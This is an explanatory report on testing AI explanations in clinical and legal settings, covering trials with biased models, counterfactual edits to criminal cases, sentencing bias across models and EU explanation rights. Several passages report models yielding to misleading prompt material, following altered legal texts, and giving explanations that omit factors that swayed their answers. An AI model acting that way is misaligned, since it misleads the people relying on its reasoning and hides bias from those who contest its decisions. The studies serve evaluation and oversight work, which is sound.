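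A clinician may need to read the original case even when every sentence in an AI-written summary is accurate. In the MedPerturb study, medical students who read AI-written summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more often than those who read the original cases, and recommended tests and other resources about 20% less often. The models' advice barely changed. The summaries may have left out or played down something that mattered to the students, and links from the summary's sentences to their sources can't show what was omitted.

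### Whether explanations help clinicians

Clinicians could in principle use explanations to catch a model's mistakes. In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points when shown alone, and by 4.4 points when shown with heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

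Other predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that leaned towards pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. These predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps left most of the harm in place, and the difference of about two points could be due to chance. Changing the patients' ages and running the model again would have revealed the age bias without a clinician having to notice it.

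A smaller study found that the effect of explanations varies between clinicians. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging models that explain their predictions with similar examples, describes a test by Nicolson and colleagues. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with its explanation as well. The explanations made them more confident but didn't significantly change how much they trusted or relied on the model, and some clinicians did worse with explanations than without. Ten participants are too few to establish who benefits. The survey found only one other study in its field that tested such explanations on people, and its participants were a medical student and a non-expert.

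In that study, the clinicians had already considered the image twice before they saw an explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from repetition. A trial can avoid this by randomly assigning people to see explanations or not, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

### What US guidance asks for

In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions doesn't count as a medical device, so its developer doesn't need a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that health professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in validation. The software should also flag relevant information about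 the patient that is missing or unusual.

The exemption doesn't cover tools that advise patients directly or software that analyses medical images, so a developer can't avoid review by adding a heatmap to an X-ray model. It best fits text-based tools for clinicians, which can help meet the condition by linking summaries to their sources.

The condition concerns whether a clinician can check the recommendation, not whether the explanation is faithful to how the model produced it. A doctor can compare a suggested dose with a published guideline without knowing how the model produced it. Such checks work less well when the recommendation is a judgment, such as how urgently to see a patient with chest pain. Even if the developer provides accurate sources, a clear description of the validation and a sensible explanation for each urgency rating, the doctor might not learn that the patient's age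 decided the rating.

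## Use in law

In law, researchers use counterfactual tests and attention maps to check models that do legal work, such as setting a sentence or deciding an appeal. Companies and public bodies could also use them to meet a legal duty to explain a decision to the person it affects. These uses call for different evidence. An audit of a thousand cases can show that a model is harsher on poor defendants on average, but someone who contests a decision needs to know how the model reached it in her own case.

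### Which edits should change a legal answer

In law, the statute usually lists which facts should affect the verdict, whereas clinicians often have to judge whether a patient's age should affect the advice they give. Theft, roughly, means taking another person's property without consent and intending to keep it. The model's verdict should therefore change if an edit makes the owner consent to the taking, but not if it changes only the defendant's name, ethnicity or wealth.

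In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) sort edits to Chinese criminal cases into these two groups. Most of the examples in the table are theirs.

| Part of the case | Edits that should change the answer | Edits that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The amount stolen crosses a legal threshold, or an intentional act becomes a careless one | The same facts appear in other words or another order |
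| People | The defendant becomes an accomplice or a repeat offender | The defendant's sex, ethnicity, wealth or education changes |
| Law | A different rule governs the case | The prompt cites a similar statute that doesn't apply, or an invented one |
| Procedure | The defendant surrendered to the police | A higher court hears the case, or the trial is public |

With x for the original case, τ(x) for the edited one and f for the model's answer, they use one measure for each group:

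invariance = share of immaterial edits with f(τ(x)) = f(x)

change alignment = share of material edits with f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)

Neither measure is very informative alone, because a model that always gives the same answer has perfect invariance and one that answers at random can have high alignment. Alignment also counts any change of answer, even to the wrong statute. Suppose a man takes a phone from a shop counter, and the facts are edited so that he tricks the assistant into handing it over. The answer should change from theft to fraud, but a change to robbery would also count. The researchers therefore also score whether the new statute is correct.

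OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for change alignment and 0.69 for choosing the right statute. When the prompt contained misleading material, such as an invented authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict, its invariance was 0.06. The model did better than this score suggests, because the answer is a list of statutes and adding even one apparently counts as a change. An F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct lists, was 0.40. To interpret the 0.06, an evaluator would also need to know how often the list changes when the model is given the same case twice.

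The researchers' own system, LexGuard, did better, with an alignment of 0.84 and an invariance of 0.26. It translates statutes into logical conditions, has one copy of the model argue for the prosecution and another for the defence, and uses a separate program to check which conditions the facts meet. On statutes that are easy to confuse, LexGuard chose exactly the right ones 88.7% of the time, while GPT-5.2 alone did so 58.6% of the time. The two may not have been tested on the same cases, because LexGuard's three percentages on this test correspond to counts out of 62 and GPT-5.2's to counts out of 391.

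A material edit is hard to write well. *PROSE* (2026) gives a model detailed instructions for turning a guilty case into an innocent one. The edit must change one element of the offence and keep the rest of the case, without adding people, places or harm. If the defendant committed several thefts, the new fact must clear him of all of them, because any remaining theft would still make him guilty. The edit also can't use self-defence, mental disorder or age, since these would acquit him under a different doctrine.

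### Sentences and the defendant's background

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested immaterial edits to 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They changed one characteristic at a time, using 65 characteristics with 161 possible values in total, which gave 177,100 versions. Some characteristics described the defendant or the victim, such as sex, ethnicity and wealth. Others concerned the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Sixteen models set sentences for these cases. For each characteristic, the researchers left out offences to which it is legally relevant. For example, they didn't test a defendant's occupation in cases of accepting bribes, where it can be part of the offence.

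On average, changing a characteristic changed the outcome in more than 15% of cases, even with the models at temperature zero. Some of this is noise, because models can answer an identical prompt differently even at that setting. A further analysis therefore compared the versions of each judgment to see whether a characteristic made sentences consistently longer or shorter. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. Women generally got shorter sentences in models where the defendant's sex mattered, and people registered in rural areas tended to get longer ones where household registration mattered. Earlier research found similar patterns in human courts' decisions.

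For 14 of 15 models, Hu and colleagues found more significant effects than chance would explain. Each model had 96 comparisons, so about five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and there would be ten or more only about 2% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Because all the comparisons for a model use the same judgments, a cluster of false positives is more likely than that. The number of significant effects also doesn't show how large they are. With up to 1,100 matched cases per characteristic, even a small difference in sentence length can be significant.

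More accurate models had a larger number of significant biases, and models with more random answers had fewer. Hu and colleagues think the randomness may hide biases. If so, a developer could lower the number of significant biases by raising the model's temperature, without making its treatment of any defendant fairer.

The models were inaccurate as well as biased. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, so most of the models would have been unfit to set sentences even without the bias. Most were small or medium-sized and didn't reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

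### Changing the rule and the precedent

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, tested whether models respond to the governing rule. They reused an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run with 61 US federal judges. In the hypothetical case, a woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

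The accident happens in one of these states, and both people live in the other. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers take to be the state where both people live. Moving the case from Wyoming to South Dakota should therefore reverse the answer. The researchers also changed which person was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. This change should not affect the answer.

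| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

None of the models favoured the more sympathetic person. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the law of the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. It would have had a perfect score on South Dakota cases alone, so the fault showed only because the test also changed the rule.

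GPT-5's perfect score comes from 200 answers, 25 for each of eight versions of a single dispute, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do on other kinds of case. The judges' low score is also open to interpretation. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard allows only one answer, and the judges had just 50 minutes. The judges may also have thought the cap unjust. They applied it in 31% of cases, while the law as the experiment defines it required the cap in 46%.

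An earlier study by the same researchers changed the precedent. In Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, the case is an appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes. The defendant is either a remorseful Croat or an unrepentant Serb. The precedent either supports the conviction or suggests that it needs proof that he directed his help specifically at the crimes. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when the precedent supported it and in about 76% when it pointed the other way. The researchers conclude that it applies precedent correctly. It did respond in the right direction, but it still went against the second precedent about three times out of four. (The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so this wasn't necessarily a legal error.)

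GPT-4o showed no sympathy effect with the basic prompt, but some other models did. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher towards him at one of two temperature settings. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it read summaries of the longest documents. That seems unlikely, since they report that the cues were only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o read in full.

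### Changing the text of the law

An evaluator can also edit the legal texts that a model receives with a question. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union legal act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. They then altered the texts, changing the date a rule took effect, the cases it covers, or which of two rules takes priority. They report that models often followed the altered texts over what they had learned in training, and that larger models did so more often. Medical models made better use of reliable sources.

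Molfetta and colleagues count it as a failure if the altered text misleads the model, and their prompt allows the model to disregard a source that looks wrong. In the car accident experiment, following the supplied text was correct, even though the text was out of date. The Kansas Supreme Court had struck down the damages cap in 2019, after the original experiment, and GPT-5 earned its perfect score by treating the cap as valid. One test can therefore penalise a model for being misled by a text when another would credit it for following the law as supplied. Before editing a legal text, an evaluator needs to decide whether the model should treat that text as authoritative, and the prompt should make this clear.

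### Earlier work on highlighting

Before large language models, researchers trained smaller models to predict how a court would decide, then checked which parts of the text affected the predictions. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) studied models that predicted whether Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court would approve or dismiss an appeal. Three legal experts marked the passages that supported or opposed the outcome in 108 cases written in German, French or Italian. The researchers removed one to four sentences at a time, a technique called *occlusion*, and recorded the change in the model's confidence. They classed the removed text as supporting the prediction if confidence fell and as opposing it if confidence rose.

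The table shows F1 scores for identifying the passages that the experts had marked as supporting the outcome. The last column gives the approximate score for choosing between "supports" and "opposes" by coin toss. If a share p of the removed texts are supporting, this score is p/(p + 0.5). In German, 1,243 of the 12,568 removed texts were supporting, which gives 0.099/0.599, or about 16.5%.

| Language | Lowest and highest of six models | Coin toss |
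|---|---|---|
| German | 15.1% to 27.0% | 16.5% |
| French | 40.2% to 48.5% | 43.8% |
| Italian | 11.2% to 19.7% | 4.1% |

French had the highest scores only because its supporting passages were so common. The models beat chance most clearly in Italian. For passages that opposed the outcome, every score was below 4%, about what random guessing would give. Santosh and colleagues also found that changes in training that improved the predictions didn't always bring the models closer to the experts.

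The same study tested an immaterial edit, *lower court insertion*, which replaced the name of the court that had heard the case earlier (about seven words in a text of 350) with that of another court. With one model, this turned 4.9% of the Italian predictions from approval to dismissal and 4.2% the other way. The models had apparently learned that appeals from some courts succeed more often. Readers can interpret this result without expert opinion about which passages matter, as long as they agree that the name of the lower court shouldn't decide an appeal.

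Other researchers compared models with experts on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Santosh and colleagues describe a 2021 dataset for training models to pick out the facts behind a decision. In a 2022 study, researchers identified words that correlate with the court's decisions but have no legal relevance, and trained models to rely on them less, to make the models' explanations agree better with the experts' choices. A counterfactual test can check whether a model has stopped using such words, because replacing them should then no longer change its predictions.

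In a study published in 2021, Karl Branting and colleagues tested with 61 people whether highlighting text according to a model's attention weights helped them make legal decisions. The highlighting made no measurable difference to their speed or accuracy, though the weights may still have reflected what the model used.

### Written reasons as justifications

A judge's opinion justifies a result by explaining why the law supports it, but those reasons may not be what led the judge to that result. Comparing a model's legal reasoning with judges' opinions may therefore not show whether the model reasons as judges do.

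The war crimes experiment is good evidence of this. When precedent supported the conviction, the human judges upheld it every time for the unsympathetic defendant but only 40% of the time for the sympathetic one. None of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Only 31 judges took part across the four versions of the case, so the percentages are rough, but the overall sympathy effect was statistically significant. The judges in the car accident case seem to have avoided the damages cap, yet most of their opinions didn't mention how it would limit the woman's compensation. The judges weren't necessarily dishonest, since people can be unaware of what influences them.

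A model's explanations can also omit a factor that affected its answer. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, the defendant's character did affect its answer, though its explanations never mentioned this. Posner and Saran think this made GPT-4o more like a human judge, but it was more likely to endorse the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of the effect on human judges. Only this prompt, out of several, produced such an effect, so the result could be due to chance.

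Agreement between a model's explanation and a judge's opinion is evidence that the explanation is plausible and legally sound, but not that it is faithful. Soundness is still valuable in law, because an appeal court can check whether the stated reasons support the result without knowing what the judge was thinking. It could check a model's reasons in the same way. But a party who suspects that her ethnicity or poverty affected the outcome cannot find out from a sound opinion that doesn't mention it. The researchers found the sympathy effect only by changing the defendant and comparing the decisions.

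This also makes judges' opinions risky training material. As Posner and Saran point out, a model that fully imitated judges would decide cases partly on non-legal grounds and explain its decisions purely in terms of law. It would do well on any test that compared its decisions and explanations with those of real judges, but its explanations would be unfaithful.

### Counterfactuals as a legal remedy

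The second use of these measures is to explain a decision to the person it affects. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that companies tell people what would have led to a different result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her loan because she earns €24,000, and would have approved it if she earned €29,000. This doesn't require the bank to publish its algorithm or the applicant to understand it.

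To find such an explanation, a program searches for a changed version x′ of the person's data x that gets the desired score y′ and is as close as possible to the original:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's score and d measures the distance between the two versions. Raising λ makes the program get closer to the desired score. The choice of distance can determine which explanation the applicant receives. Suppose she needs 0.10 more points, each extra €1,000 of income adds 0.02, and settling either of her two unpaid bills adds 0.06. She could earn €5,000 more or settle both bills. If €1,000 counts as one unit of distance and a bill as 1.5, settling both bills is the smaller change (3 units compared with 5). If a bill counts as four units instead, earning more is the smaller change (5 compared with 8). Both explanations are true, but she may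 find one much easier to act on.

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result in future. One counterfactual may not do all three. A loan applicant who learns that she would have been approved if she were ten years younger may have grounds for a complaint, but she can't change her age. A company could also tell an applicant that a higher income would have reversed the decision, and leave out that a different ethnicity would have reversed it too. An applicant who suspects discrimination therefore needs to be able to ask about a particular characteristic, and someone independent may have to run the test.

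If a company uses a language model to make a decision, it has to test for itself whether a change to the input would have reversed that decision. It can't rely on asking the model, because the changes models suggested often failed to reverse the answer when Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested them.

### The Court of Justice ruling

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the meaning of this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost only €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

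A customer is entitled to an explanation of how an automated credit decision was made, and the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it applied so that she can understand which of her personal data it used. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or a court, which will weigh the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

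A counterfactual test can show a customer who was refused a contract whether her income or address affected the result, and how either would have had to change for a different one. It can also help her challenge an error. If the company recorded an unpaid bill that doesn't exist, running the assessment without the bill will show whether the mistake led to the refusal. But a few counterfactuals don't describe the whole procedure, including where the company got its data and whether an employee reviewed the score.

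An attention map would be a poor substitute for a counterfactual test. It might show that a model gave a lot of weight to the line with the customer's address, but not whether the address counted for or against her or whether it changed the result, so she would have nothing definite to challenge.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and tools that help courts interpret facts and law. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions covering accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, avoiding too much reliance on it, and overriding it. If an organisation uses the system to help make a decision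 with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, Article 86 gives that person a right to have the organisation explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk category. The amendment did not delay some other transparency duties, including those for systems that interact directly with people, according to AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator. The European Commission has also proposed changes to data protection law, but these were still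 under negotiation when the amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Duty | What a counterfactual test could add | What an attention map could add |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, information for the organisation that uses the system | Measured effects of material and immaterial edits, for the kinds of case the system will handle | Little, unless the developer has tested the map's faithfulness on this model and reports the results |
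| Article 14, human oversight | Warnings about known weaknesses, and a way to rerun a doubtful case with one fact changed | A quick way to find passages worth rereading, at the risk of adding unearned confidence |
| Article 86, explanation for the person affected | Evidence of which facts changed the system's output in her case | No reliable account of why the system gave that output |

None of these tests would be enough to comply with the articles. A developer could measure a bias accurately and still break the law by leaving it in place. An official who has the tools to rerun a case also needs the time and authority to do so.

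Article 86 raises a further difficulty because it covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help. Suppose an official reads a model's recommendation to refuse a benefit and then refuses it. A counterfactual test can show that the model would have recommended approval if the applicant had lived elsewhere, but not whether the official would have refused anyway. To find out what part the system played, the agency could have officials record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation. If an official then changes her mind, the agency has some evidence that the recommendation influenced her, and the test can help explain what led the model to make it.
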